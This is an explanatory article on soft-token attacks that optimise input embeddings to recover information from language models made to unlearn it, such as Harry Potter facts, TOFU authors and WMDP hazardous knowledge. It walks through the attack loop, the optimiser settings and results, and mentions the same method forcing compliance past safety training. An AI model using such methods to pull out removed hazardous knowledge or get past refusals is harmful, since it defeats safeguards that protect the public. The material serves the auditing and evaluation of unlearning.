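# Soft-token attacks on language models that have been made to unlearn

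## Unlearning, and why its success is hard to check

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen information from a trained model without retraining the whole model. In a much-studied trial, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) altered Llama 2, Meta's downloadable language model, until it completed most sentences about Harry as though it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. When Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, asked the altered model for the name of Harry's godfather, the reply described a boy from a wealthy family in the detective novel *The Cuckoo's Calling*. They then added a few vectors (lists of numbers that need not stand for any word) to the same question, and the model correctly named Sirius Black. They had optimised the vectors to make the reply open with a confident yes, and the target opening did not contain the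 name.

On 55 such questions, the original Llama 2 answered 34.5% correctly and the altered model 3.6%. The best version of the attack raised the altered model's score to 30.9%, though here a question counted as correct if the right answer appeared in any of many outputs.

Schwinn and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had kept much of its Harry Potter knowledge. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that such vectors can make a model produce any text, even random characters, and that a successful attack therefore reveals nothing about what the model learned. The two groups disagree about whether a correct answer under attack comes from the model's weights or from the added vectors.

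### From text to probabilities

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in the vocabulary the model holds an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token inside the model, and it looks these up in a table. From that point on there are only numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which turns the lists it receives into new lists, the layer's activations. The weights, billions of numbers that training has set, determine how. At the end comes one score for every token in the vocabulary, a logit, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

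$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A decoding rule then picks a token, either the most likely one (greedy decoding) or one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). The chosen token is added to the text, and the calculation repeats. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it.

Unlearning changes the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. After the words "Harry Potter studies", Llama 2 originally gave "magic" a probability of 22% and "the" about 9%. By step 120 of Eldan and Russinovich's procedure, the probability of "magic" was zero to four decimal places, and that of "the" had risen to 57%.

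Someone who types a question can only give the model vectors from its embedding table, but someone who runs the model on their own machine can bypass the table and feed any vector to the first layer. Such a vector is called a soft token, and one or more soft tokens in the input make a soft prompt. A soft-token attack, or embedding-space attack, searches for soft tokens that make the model produce a text the attacker wants, without changing the model's weights.

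### The retrained model as the standard

Suppose a model's owner has to get certain documents out of it. Those documents are the forget set, and the data whose effect should stay are the retain set. The surest remedy is to discard the model and train a new one on everything except the forget set. That retrained model is the ideal which unlearning tries to match: Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define the goal as a model that behaves as if its training had never included the forget set. (Whether this is the right standard for every purpose is a question of its own.)

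Exact unlearning meets the ideal in full. In Chen and colleagues' notation, the unlearned model $f_u$ must give each output $y$ the same probability as the retrained model $f_{ret}$ does:

$$p(f_u(x) = y) = p(f_{ret}(x) = y)$$

Retraining achieves this by definition. Another method takes less computation: it divides the training data among many models that answer jointly, so a deletion request requires retraining only the models that saw the deleted records. This method isn't available for a single large language model, and retraining one is impractical for most purposes. Llama 2's original training took more than 184,000 GPU hours, compared with about one for Eldan and Russinovich's alteration.

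Researchers therefore use approximate unlearning, which edits the existing model and aims only to bring it within some bounded error of the retrained one. Most methods have no proof that they stay within any such bound, as Chen and colleagues note, so researchers have to judge them by testing. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field up to the middle of 2026 and found that none of the methods they reviewed produces the equivalent of a retrained model.

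### The main methods

Ordinary training adjusts the weights so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a given text. For a question $q$ with an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, use the average

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_i \log P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

where $a_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$.

*Gradient ascent* raises this loss on the forget set, making the original answers less and less likely. It supplies no replacement answer, and because the loss has no upper limit, training has no natural stopping point. It also damages knowledge that should be kept. In Eldan and Russinovich's example, Harry introduces himself with "My name is", and penalising the word "Harry" there mostly damages the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is".

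*Gradient difference* is meant to limit the damage by raising the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. It minimises $-L(\text{forget}) + L(\text{retain})$, where $L$ is the average loss over each set. The retain set helps, but Maini and colleagues still saw models' output degrade into gibberish after as few as two passes through the data.

*Training to answer "I don't know"* uses ordinary gradient descent instead of gradient ascent. Maini and colleagues paired each forget-set question with one of a hundred phrasings of that reply, then trained the model on these pairs and the retain set.

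*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, comes from a family of techniques that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps only the rejected half and puts the forget-set answers there. Let $r$ be the probability of such an answer under the current weights divided by its probability under the original ones. The loss is the average of

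$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

with $\beta$ a positive setting. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The factor equals 1 at the start, when $r = 1$, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has become ten times less likely gets a push of only about 0.18. This is why *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) treats NPO as a stabilised form of gradient ascent: the pressure fades on answers the model has already stopped giving.

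The last method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), trains the model's activations instead of its answers. It fixes a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and updates the weights of only three layers. For text from the forget set, training pushes the activations $M(t)$ at one chosen layer towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$, a large multiple of $\mathbf{u}$, by minimising $\|M(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2$ over the tokens $t$. For harmless text, a second term keeps the activations close to those of the original model. When the hazardous subject comes up, later layers then receive activations they cannot process.

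### Three test beds

Eldan and Russinovich used a different method to make the *Who's Harry Potter* model. They estimated what a model that had never seen the books would predict at each point in them, and they did this in two ways. They replaced about 1,500 telltale terms with generic ones ("Quidditch" became "Skyball") and recorded what Llama 2 predicted next. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books and marked down every token whose score rose. They then fine-tuned the existing model, or trained it a little more, on the combined predictions. This cut a familiarity score over 300 test prompts from 0.290 to 0.007. Some traces of the books survived. For example, the model still completed a sentence about the wizards' insult for people of non-magical parentage with "Mudblood".

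Eldan and Russinovich combined two models' scores to make their training labels, then fine-tuned the weights on those labels. Schwinn and colleagues attacked the published, fine-tuned model. Hu and colleagues class this method among those that leave the original weights in place and interfere only with the choice of output, which does not fit the published model.

The model has a serious weakness as a test bed because nobody has a Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter. The web text used to train such models is full of the books, their films and discussion of both, so nobody knows how many of the 55 questions a truly retrained model would get right. Chen and colleagues add that the test bed has no standard set of questions, and they do not consider it a good benchmark.

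TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, removes that difficulty by inventing the facts. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 authors who do not exist, with 20 questions and answers on each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 200 and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Two comparisons come cheaply. A model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors plays the part of the retrained model, and the model as it was before any fine-tuning is a never-trained model, one that has not seen the forget set in any form. (Chen and colleagues warn that this second guarantee lapses for models released after TOFU itself went online.)

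The never-trained model is useful partly because it shows how well a model can score without knowing the facts. On ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, Llama 2 scored 0.36 before fine-tuning on the invented authors and 0.98 after. TOFU's answers repeat much of the wording of their questions, so a model can match many words while getting the fact wrong. A rise in ROUGE under attack therefore may not mean that the model has recovered the fact.

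Maini and colleagues also built a stricter test. For each forget-set question, they divide the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrased true one. They then check whether the distribution of these ratios differs detectably between the unlearned model and the model that never saw those authors. Even with only two authors to forget, none of the four methods they tried produced a model statistically indistinguishable from the one that never saw them.

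WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, covers material that developers have a stronger reason to remove. It consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. RMU lowered the score of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Here too, there is no model that never saw the material to compare with, because the underlying science is spread through ordinary training data.

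### What a wrong answer leaves open

All the figures above that come from plain questions are limited because a reply shows only which tokens the decoding rule picked. The rule may pick a wrong answer even when the right one ranks just behind it. Maini and colleagues use the term "illusion of forgetting" for cases where the model starts to answer wrongly but the probability it gives to the true answer has not changed. For example, a model trained to say "I don't know" can learn a new way to begin its replies without losing anything that would have followed the old beginning.

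Rewording a prompt can also recover supposedly unlearned information. Chen and colleagues put their prompts in chat format and rephrased the questions by hand, and the Who's Harry Potter model revealed all the supposedly unlearned information in their set. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, recovered many lost answers from other unlearned models by adding a line that told the model to focus on certain words of the question. They changed no weights, and the added words came from the question, not the answer. It is hard to see how this could work if the information were gone.

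Li and colleagues recognised the problem with their own scores, so they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the right option from the activations of models treated with RMU. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. In the same paper they concede that a method which alters three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Both remarks are fair, because the probes tested only one way of extracting the knowledge from particular activations, and a stronger method might recover more. That possibility is the reason for trying soft-token attacks on unlearned models.

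A soft-token attack requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and the gradients computed from them. Developers have this access to their own models and can grant it to outside auditors, and anyone has it to a model published for download. A customer who reaches a model only through a text interface does not, because the interface accepts words and looks up their embeddings itself. Shankar and colleagues list soft-prompt optimisation among the tools of a "grey-box" attacker, who knows a model's architecture or how it was unlearned but lacks full access. That seems to overstate what such an attacker can do, at least for the attack as Schwinn and colleagues run it, because every step follows a gradient through the model, and computing that gradient requires the weights.

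## How soft tokens are optimised

A soft-token attack uses the same calculation as prompt tuning, an older way of adapting a language model to a task. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, so each task needs its own copy of the model. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) kept the weights fixed and trained only a few vectors, which they placed in front of every input. For the largest model they tested, a version of Google's T5 with 11 billion weights, a five-token soft prompt has 20,480 numbers (4,096 per token).

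Without a soft prompt, a model with weights $\theta$ gives the output $Y$ for an input $X$ with probability $\Pr_\theta(Y \mid X)$. Prompt tuning puts a soft prompt $P$ in front of the input and works with

$$\Pr_{\theta;\theta_P}(Y \mid [P;X])$$

where $\theta_P$ stands for the numbers in the soft prompt. Training changes $\theta_P$ and nothing else. Lester and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps, with 32 worked examples at each step, on each of eight standard English comprehension tasks. They tried soft prompts of 1 to 150 tokens. On the 11-billion-weight model prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning, and even a single soft token did well. Researchers are still refining the technique, in work such as *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026).

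Lester and colleagues also looked for the real tokens whose embeddings lay closest to each trained vector. These tokens included the task's output labels, even when training had started from random numbers, and the researchers took this as a sign that training stores the expected outputs in the prompt. In prompts trained on a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of which concern nature or science, words such as "science" and "technology" often lay close to the vectors. This suggested that a prompt may also prepare the model for a subject.

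Both ideas appear again in the dispute over unlearning. In elicitation, soft tokens prepare the model for a subject and so help bring out information held in its weights. Answer-forcing uses soft tokens that store the output, so the model repeats information that the optimisation put into them.

### From a task to a single output

Chen and colleagues describe the soft-token attack as an extreme case of prompt tuning, in which the attacker trains a separate soft prompt for each question. A soft prompt for a whole task has to work on thousands of examples, so it gains little from fitting any one of them, whereas a prompt trained on a single question is free to fit that question exactly.

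The unlearned Llama 2 responded to the question "What is the name of the village near Hogwarts?" with an account of a "Harry Snow" series. An attacker who wants the response to begin "Indeed, the village is named" proceeds as follows.

1. Look up $E(q)$, the embeddings of the tokens in the question $q$.
2. Append $n$ soft tokens $S = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, each as long as an embedding.
3. Append the embeddings of the target text $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ and run the frozen model over the whole row. A single pass gives the probability of every target token, because the model predicts the next token at each position.
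4. Compute the usual training loss, known as cross-entropy, on the target text:

$$L(q,S,y) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_\theta\big(y_j \mid E(q), S, y_{<j}\big)$$

5. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient $\nabla_S L$, which tells how the loss would change if each number in $S$ changed slightly. The weights enter this calculation but keep their values.
6. Move the soft tokens a small step against the gradient, $S \leftarrow S - \alpha \nabla_S L$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
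7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for a fixed number of rounds or until the target text is likely enough. Then let the model write freely.

Unlearning by gradient ascent changes the weights to raise this same loss on the forget set, while the attack changes the input to lower it for the target text.

The soft tokens come after the question so that the attacker can process the question once and reuse the result in every round, a saving that Chen and colleagues point out. This is possible because a model such as Llama works from left to right, so later tokens cannot change how it processes earlier ones. Schwinn and colleagues considered changing the question's embeddings but decided against it because the attack might overfit and spoil the text that followed.

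In step 7, Schwinn and colleagues give the model the question, the soft tokens and the target text, then let it write 100 more tokens. The target text, a confident opening to an answer, is therefore present even if the optimisation failed to make it likely, and it might bring out some answers by itself. A run with the opening but no soft tokens would separate the two effects. Schwinn and colleagues instead compared the attack with repeated sampling and two ways of reading the model's intermediate layers, which do not separate them.

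### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a model has no layers and can give only three answers to "What is the capital of France?" Each answer has an output vector: $A = (1,0)$ for Paris, $B = (0,1)$ for Rome and $C = (-1,-1)$ for Madrid. The logit of an answer is the dot product of its output vector with a single soft token $s$. The attacker wants the model to answer "Rome", starts from $s = (0,0)$ and uses plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.5.

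For this model the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_s L = p_A A + p_B B + p_C C - B$$

where $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ are the current probabilities. At the start all three are one third, the weighted sum of the vectors is $(0,0)$, and the gradient is $-B$. The first step therefore moves the soft token straight towards $B$, to $(0, 0.5)$. The logits are now 0, 0.5 and −0.5, and the softmax gives Rome a probability of $1.65/(1 + 1.65 + 0.61) = 0.51$. At the new position the gradient is $(0.12, -0.68)$, so the second step leads to $(-0.06, 0.84)$.

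| Step | Soft token | Paris (A) | Rome (B) | Madrid (C) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 2 | (−0.06, 0.84) | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

After two steps, a false answer is the model's most likely output. To make "Paris" the most likely output instead, the attacker replaces the final $B$ in the gradient with $A$, and the probability of Paris rises through the same values, 0.33, 0.51 and 0.62. If the target is Madrid, the probability rises faster, from 0.33 to 0.69 and then 0.82, because Madrid's vector is longer. The calculation does not depend on which city is the capital of France.

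The toy model has no stored knowledge, which makes the comparison a little unfair to real models. Adding a fixed bonus of 1 to Paris's logit imitates weights that hold the right answer. Paris then starts at a probability of 0.58 and, when it is the target, rises to 0.68 and then 0.75. Rome starts at 0.21 and, when it is the target, rises to 0.36 and then 0.50, while Paris falls to 0.39, so two steps are enough to overcome the true answer's head start. In a real model, such a head start might appear as a difference in how hard an answer is to produce, and Chen and colleagues built their test on that idea.

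### Two recipes

The two groups run the same loop with very different settings. Schwinn and colleagues use signed gradient descent:

$$S \leftarrow S - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_S L)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every number in the soft tokens moves by exactly $\alpha$ unless its gradient is zero. In the toy model, the second step would lead to $(-0.5, 1)$ instead of $(-0.06, 0.84)$, and Rome would reach 0.69. Schwinn and colleagues also tried plain gradient descent, a version that rescales the gradient, a version with momentum, and the Adam optimiser. They found signed steps the most stable.

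Chen and colleagues use AdamW, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. For each number $s$ in the soft tokens, with gradient $g$, it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2 \qquad s \leftarrow s - \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The full method also corrects both averages in the early steps and shrinks $s$ slightly at each step. Each number moves by about $\alpha$ per step if its gradient keeps the same sign, and by less if the sign keeps changing.

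| | Signed gradient descent | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Steps | 100 | up to 3,000 |
| Soft tokens | 1, 5 or 20, fixed in advance | 1 at first, doubled after each failure, up to 16 |
| Starting point | embeddings of a row of exclamation marks | embeddings of randomly chosen real tokens |
| Target text | an opening without the answer | the complete answer |
| Result measured | share of questions with a correct answer in any output | number of soft tokens needed |

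The step counts matter because they limit how far a soft token can move. In Schwinn and colleagues' recipe, each number in a soft token can move at most 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 from its starting value. In Chen and colleagues' recipe, it can move at most about 3,000 × 0.005 = 15. The vectors may usually travel less than these upper limits, but Chen and colleagues clearly search a far larger space. Schwinn and colleagues deliberately set no limit on the size of the change, so only the short run restricts their vectors.

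The number of soft tokens needed to produce an answer also depends on the step limit. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer in their sets. A count of soft tokens is therefore meaningful only for a fixed number of steps, which they use when they compare models. They have released example code for repeating the work in LLMart, an Intel software library that can optimise either real text or input embeddings.

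The signed recipe uses the cumulative success rate, which is the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once over several attempts. Schwinn and colleagues are inconsistent about the number of attempts. Their main text gives 20 per attack, spread evenly over the run, but their appendix gives one after each of the 100 steps in the unlearning experiments. A given score is less impressive with 100 attempts than with 20, because each extra attempt is another chance to produce the right answer.

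A third group, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), used the loop without a question in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* to test how much text a single vector can make a frozen model reproduce. They made the whole text the target and ran AdamW at a learning rate of 0.01 for up to 5,000 steps, stopping early once the model got every token right. A run took from about a dozen seconds to 20 minutes on one graphics processor, depending on the model and the length of the text.

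Kuratov and colleagues also optimised many vectors for the same 64-token passage, each from a different random start. All of them reproduced the passage perfectly, but vectors for the same passage were often no more similar in direction than vectors for different passages. Points on the straight line between two working vectors gave errors in every case they examined. An auditor is therefore unlikely to be able to tell whether a soft token holds an answer by looking at where it lies.

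### One question or many

So far each question has had soft tokens of its own. This is an individual attack, and for question $q_i$ with target text $y_i$ it solves

$$\min_{S_i} L(q_i, S_i, y_i)$$

A universal attack looks for one set of soft tokens that works for all $N$ questions at once, by minimising their average loss:

$$\min_{S} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(q_i, S, y_i)$$

The target text can differ from question to question. For the Harry Potter questions, Schwinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write a separate opening for each one and checked by hand that none revealed the answer. For TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, they used "Sure, the answer is" for every question.

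A universal attack is closer to prompt tuning because in both, the same soft tokens must work for many examples. The attack's tokens can hold little information that helps with only one question, and a researcher can test them on questions not used in the optimisation.

On the Harry Potter questions, the shared vectors unexpectedly did better than vectors made for each question alone, and an attack with 20 soft tokens did worse than the same attack with one. Schwinn and colleagues attribute both results to overfitting, in which vectors with too much freedom fit the opening so closely that the answer after it gets worse.

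### Decoding from the intermediate layers

A language model normally computes logits only from the activations of its last layer. Applying the same output step to an earlier layer's activations gives a rough picture of what the model would predict if it stopped there. Schwinn and colleagues add this to their attack in case the later layers suppress information about the answer that is present midway through the model.

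At each position, the researchers take the most likely token from every layer. Only the last layer's token is added to the model's input for the next position. The researchers join the tokens from each of the other layers into a separate text, then look for the correct answer in all of the texts, including the last layer's.

On the Harry Potter questions, Schwinn and colleagues found that the extra layers raised the best universal attack from 25.5% to 30.9% and the best individual attack from 20% to 25.5%. There were 55 questions, so each gain is three more correct answers. The last layer produced the most correct answers, and the first 16 produced none. On TOFU, the extra layers made little difference.

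Three questions are weak evidence that later layers suppress the answer. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers, so decoding all of them after each of 100 steps produces 3,200 texts per question instead of 100. Counting more texts can raise a cumulative success rate but cannot lower it. To show that the intermediate layers hold something the last layer lacks, one would have to compare their texts with an equal number of extra texts from the last layer.

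### Searching over real tokens

An attacker could instead look for ordinary tokens with the same effect, though these are much harder to find than soft tokens. A prompt made of ordinary tokens would work through any text interface, and an auditor could read it and check whether it contained the answer.

Finding the best wording for a prompt is hard partly because there are so many possibilities. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about $3 \times 10^{25}$ different sequences of five, too many for an attacker to try. With soft tokens, the attacker can follow the gradient. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a review of parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, describes soft prompts as a way to turn the discrete search for wording into a continuous problem. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss, and each step can adjust all the soft tokens at once.

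Real tokens don't allow small steps. Replacing one token with another is a jump between two fixed embeddings, and a gradient is reliable only close to the point where the attacker computed it. One method, greedy coordinate gradient, uses it as a rough estimate all the same. If the current token has embedding $e$ and a candidate has embedding $e'$, the estimated change in the loss is

$$(e' - e)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

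The method shortlists the replacements with the lowest estimated loss, runs the model on some of them to measure the true loss, and keeps the best one. It is slow because it must repeat these steps for each replacement it makes.

Soft tokens can also reach lower losses than any real token. A soft token can take the value of any real embedding, so the best soft token is at least as good as the best real one, and usually better. Suppose the three cities in the toy model are also its only possible inputs, with the same vectors as before. The best real input for producing "Rome" is then the token "Rome", which gives a probability of 0.67. Gradient descent on a soft token exceeds this on its third step, reaching 0.70, and a soft token at $(0, 5)$ gives 0.99.

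Schwinn and colleagues found that converting finished soft tokens back to text, by rounding each to the nearest real embedding, does not produce effective attacks. Chen and colleagues consider searches over real tokens weaker than soft-token attacks and say they need more computation. They note that people often use these searches to force only the beginning of a reply, hoping the model will continue, and doubt this would be enough to recover a particular unlearned passage. They also suggest that this weakness might make real tokens better for auditing, because a method that cannot produce every output might distinguish between models.

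### What the target text contains

The choice of target text matters most for interpreting a result. An affirmative target contains only the opening of a reply, such as "Indeed, the village is named", while a full-answer target also includes the answer, "Hogsmeade". The algorithm is the same for both, and these two targets differ by a single word.

The optimised soft tokens depend on the question, the model's weights, the target text and the starting point. If the target text contains the answer, "Hogsmeade", each update makes that name more likely, and information about it can pass from the target into the soft tokens. If the target stops before the name, the attacker has given the optimisation no information about the answer. When the model then writes "Hogsmeade", its weights must have contributed something, unless it made a lucky guess.

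Guessing is a concern with an affirmative target, because a model that has to begin with "Yes" or "Certainly" must then continue, and it may produce a plausible name whether or not it retains the right one. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their target made the model invent more. The cumulative success rate adds to the problem because the scorer, who knows the answer, credits the model if any output contains it. A common first name could turn up by chance in a hundred attempts, though "Hogsmeade" almost certainly could not.

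A full-answer target requires the attacker to know the answer beforehand, so finding it in the output proves little. Chen and colleagues chose full answers to test whether an answer is harder to produce from an unlearned model than from the model before unlearning. If the weights had lost the answer, the soft tokens would have to supply more of it, and the attacker might need more of them. The number needed on a never-trained model gives a baseline for weights that have never held the answer. An auditor who has the forget set can run this comparison, but someone trying to discover an unknown fact cannot. Chen and colleagues suspect that part of the answer might be enough as a target, which would help an attacker who already knows roughly what the model has unlearned.

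*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, treats both groups' work as one kind of attack, an extreme form of prompt tuning that can produce nearly arbitrary text. This fairly describes the method's power and how Chen and colleagues use it, but it is less informative about attacks that optimise only the opening of a response, because the attacker hasn't specified the text that counts as a success. Chen and colleagues add more soft tokens whenever an attack fails, because this gives them more ways to make a known text likely. For Schwinn and colleagues, adding soft tokens lowered the success rate on the Harry Potter questions, because a closer fit to the opening did not help supply the name that had to follow it.

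## The case that soft tokens reveal knowledge left in the model

When Schwinn and colleagues attacked unlearned models, they kept all information about the answer out of the optimisation. Their case depends on this, because a correct answer that was in neither the question nor the target text must either have come from the weights or been a guess.

The idea comes from attacks on safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In these attacks the target text is an opening such as "Sure, here is a guide", and a model that has begun to comply tends to carry on. Schwinn and colleagues' individual attacks succeeded on every request for every model they tried, including two trained specifically to resist attack. A model that refuses to explain something may still hold the knowledge. The same might be true after unlearning, if fine-tuning changes how the model starts its answer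 and leaves most of what would have followed in place. Shankar and colleagues report that Łucki and colleagues, after a wider set of tests, found unlearning about as easy to undo as safety training and concluded that both mostly hide knowledge.

### Testing for the worst case

Most tests of unlearning put each question to the model once. Schwinn and colleagues argue that a model must not reveal sufficiently sensitive information even after many attempts. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which says that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A model that outputs a fact when given the right input is safe only until someone finds that input. For the same reason, they set no limit on how far the optimisation can move the soft tokens, and they describe the attack as an "interrogation tool" for unlearned models.

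Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, defend harsh tests by comparing them to engineering, where designers make buildings strong enough for loads several times greater than they expect. They also point out that the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower limit on the worst the model can do, so a tester who asks plainly and gets a wrong answer has learned little about what a more determined person would get.

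How strict the standard should be depends on whether the attacker can recognise the right answer. An attacker looking for a password can try a hundred candidates, so one correct reply in a hundred is a leak. The same hundred replies are much less useful if the attacker wants a fact and can't check it. Schwinn and colleagues' main measure, the cumulative success rate, is the same in both cases.

### The Harry Potter questions

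GPT-4 wrote the 55 questions. They have short answers, so the researchers could score a text by searching it for a keyword. When asked each question once without an attack, the original Llama 2 got 19 right (34.5%) and the unlearned model got 2 right (3.6%). The table gives the number of questions for which the attacked model produced the keyword at least once. Schwinn and colleagues gave results for the last layer alone in an earlier version of their paper. The published version has only the higher figures, which also count texts decoded from the intermediate layers.

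| Attack | 1 soft token | 5 soft tokens | 20 soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, last layer | 11 (20.0%) | 9 (16.4%) | 8 (14.5%) |
| Individual, all layers | 14 (25.5%) | 12 (21.8%) | 11 (20.0%) |
| Universal, last layer | 14 (25.5%) | 14 (25.5%) | 9 (16.4%) |
| Universal, all layers | 17 (30.9%) | 17 (30.9%) | 14 (25.5%) |

For comparison, Schwinn and colleagues ran two older extraction methods from Patil, Hase and Bansal, which look for the answer in the model's intermediate layers without changing the input. The head projection attack reads off each layer's most likely tokens, and the probability delta attack ranks tokens by how much their probability changes from one layer to the next. The attacks recovered 4 and 5 answers respectively (7.2% and 9.0%). Schwinn and colleagues took the settings for both from the earlier work but tried several versions of their own attack, so the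 comparison was not quite even, though the gap is still wide.

A rise from 2 correct answers to 17 is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but differences of two or three answers between neighbouring cells of the table could be due to that choice.

Some of the individual replies are more persuasive than the totals. When asked for the name of Hagrid's giant spider, the unlearned model first answered "Sprinkles", but under attack it answered "Aragog". It first called Harry's sport "Questing", then Quidditch under attack. For the three-headed dog in the first book, it first produced only blank lines, then "Fluffy" under attack. A model that knew nothing of the books would be very unlikely to produce "Aragog" in 20 attempts, or even in 20,000.

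Several of the replies, though, repeat their own opening or contain emojis, and one gives the dog's name only after remarks about what the dog is called in the second and third books. Schwinn and colleagues printed eight examples but no full list of successes, so it is unclear how many of the 17 answers were as hard to guess as "Aragog". This matters because some questions in the set have much easier answers. One asks for Harry's two best friends, and "Ron" is a fairly common name.

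The original model's score of 34.5% is also strangely low. Llama 2 was trained on a great deal of text about Harry Potter, and any reader of the books could answer questions like these. The way the researchers asked the questions may be partly responsible, since Chen and colleagues got the unlearned model to answer every question in their own set by changing the format and wording. If 34.5% understates the original model's knowledge, then 30.9% is further from full recovery than it looks.

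### Why fewer and shared vectors did better

The advantage of using fewer soft tokens, and of sharing them, holds throughout the table except for two ties between one token and five. Schwinn and colleagues explain the difference by overfitting to the opening.

The loss depends only on how likely the model is to produce the opening of the answer. For the question "What is Hermione's last name?", the opening was "Certainly, her last name is". Early in the run, a change that makes these words more likely may work by leading the model to treat the question as one it can answer, which would also help it produce the name. Later, the optimisation can still lower the loss by raising the probability of those exact words from, say, 0.95 to 0.99, and the adjustments that achieve this may disturb whatever the model writes next. An attack with twenty vectors has more ways to do this than an attack with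 one. A universal attack has fewer, because the same vectors must make dozens of different openings likely and can't be fitted to the wording of any single one.

To check this explanation, the researchers compared how far the vectors had moved with how well they worked. Larger movements were associated with lower success and higher perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. This is consistent with overfitting but does not isolate it as the cause, since vectors that have moved far also tend to come from late in a run.

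The same result also raises doubt about how much the soft tokens contribute to recovering the answer. If the vectors that moved least worked best, the opening alone may account for much of the attack's success, and nobody can tell how much without a run that uses only the opening. This hardly matters for whether the weights still hold the answer, since the opening doesn't contain it either.

### The invented authors

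For the second experiment, Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on TOFU's invented authors and then had it unlearn 1% of the data, which is two authors and 40 questions. They used gradient ascent for one model and gradient difference for another. Here they scored the replies with ROUGE-1, which counts single words that an answer shares with the reference answer. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{ROUGE-1 recall} = \frac{\text{words of the reference that also occur in the answer}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

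A related version, the F1 score, also penalises extra words in an answer. Schwinn and colleagues do not say which of the two they used on TOFU.

Without an attack, the model treated with gradient ascent scored 0.28 and the one treated with gradient difference scored 0.26. Under attack, the gradient ascent model's score rose to between 0.49 and 0.53, and the gradient difference model's to between 0.51 and 0.54. The number of soft tokens and whether the questions shared them made little difference.

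These figures are much weaker evidence than "Aragog". Take an invented reference answer, "The father of Elena Marsh was a baker", which has eight words. The reply "The father of Elena Marsh was a lawyer" contains seven of them and scores 0.88, although it gets the only fact wrong. The reply "A baker" is right and scores 0.25. (The F1 version gives 0.88 and 0.40, so the order is the same.)

The Llama 2 model that had never seen the invented authors still scored 0.36 on a version of ROUGE that also takes account of word order, because TOFU's answers repeat much of their questions' wording. Both unlearned models had seen the authors but scored lower than that without the attack. Unlearning had apparently damaged their ability to reply in ordinary sentences, a known side effect of gradient ascent. Some of the rise under attack may therefore come from the models restating the question fluently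 again. The rest, from about 0.36 to 0.5, could come from recovered facts or from selecting a better reply among many.

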